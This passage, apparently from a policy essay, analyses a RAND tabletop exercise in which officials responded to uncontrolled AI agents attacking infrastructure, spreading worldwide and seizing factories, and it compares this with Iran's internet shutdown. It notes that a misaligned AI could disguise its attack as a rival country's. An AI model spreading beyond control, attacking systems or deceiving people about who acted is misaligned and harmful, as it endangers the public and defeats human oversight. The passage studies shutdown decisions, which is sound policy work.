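RAND has also studied how officials might make such decisions. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe a two-hour exercise called "Robot Insurgency", which they ran four times with different people, starting in spring 2025. Vermeer was one of the organisers. The participants played senior members of the National Security Council and had to recommend a response to the president.

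| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior officials | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts from RAND and elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts from RAND and elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

In the first turn, participants learned that a huge cyberattack had struck driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks were reported around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, participants learned that the attackers were AI agents that nobody controlled. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and their motives were unknown.

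In the first turn, participants' choices depended heavily on whom they suspected. They saw an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to prepare for further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time. A misaligned AI could exploit this by making its attack look like the work of a rival country.

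Participants also looked for steps that would make sense whoever the attacker was, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be infected. Uncertainty about further attacks made them more willing to take aggressive measures, even disruptive ones.

They nevertheless wanted to limit the damage. In every run they asked whether they could shut down particular systems rather than all of them, and they doubted the government could do either well. They also asked how emergency measures would affect society, and wanted backups for services such as finance, food and health care. In the second turn, their ideas for attacking the AI ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Some wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared they would destroy equipment needed to end the crisis.

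So these officials and analysts were willing to consider serious self-inflicted harm, but wanted to know how much harm they would do. The exercise doesn't show how much harm they would have accepted. Smith and colleagues do not record how many people supported each option, and nobody lost electricity or a job because of a recommendation. Real leaders would also face pressure from companies and voters, and have to take responsibility for any deaths.

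The scenario was also a weak test of dependence. The AI was already attacking people, so there was little reason to keep it running for its work. Deciding whether to shut down a useful AI that was only under suspicion would be much harder. The exercise was set 12 to 18 months in the future, with society otherwise much as it was in 2025, so it can't show what leaders would do after another decade of growing reliance on AI.

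Iran's internet shutdown is better evidence of how much harm a real government will inflict on its own people. Its leaders cut off about 90 million people for months during a war, after a 20-day blackout during protests in January. Many of the losses fell on workers and small businesses, who had no say in the decision. A government that believed an AI threatened its own survival might act just as drastically, even if most of its citizens would rather risk leaving the AI running.
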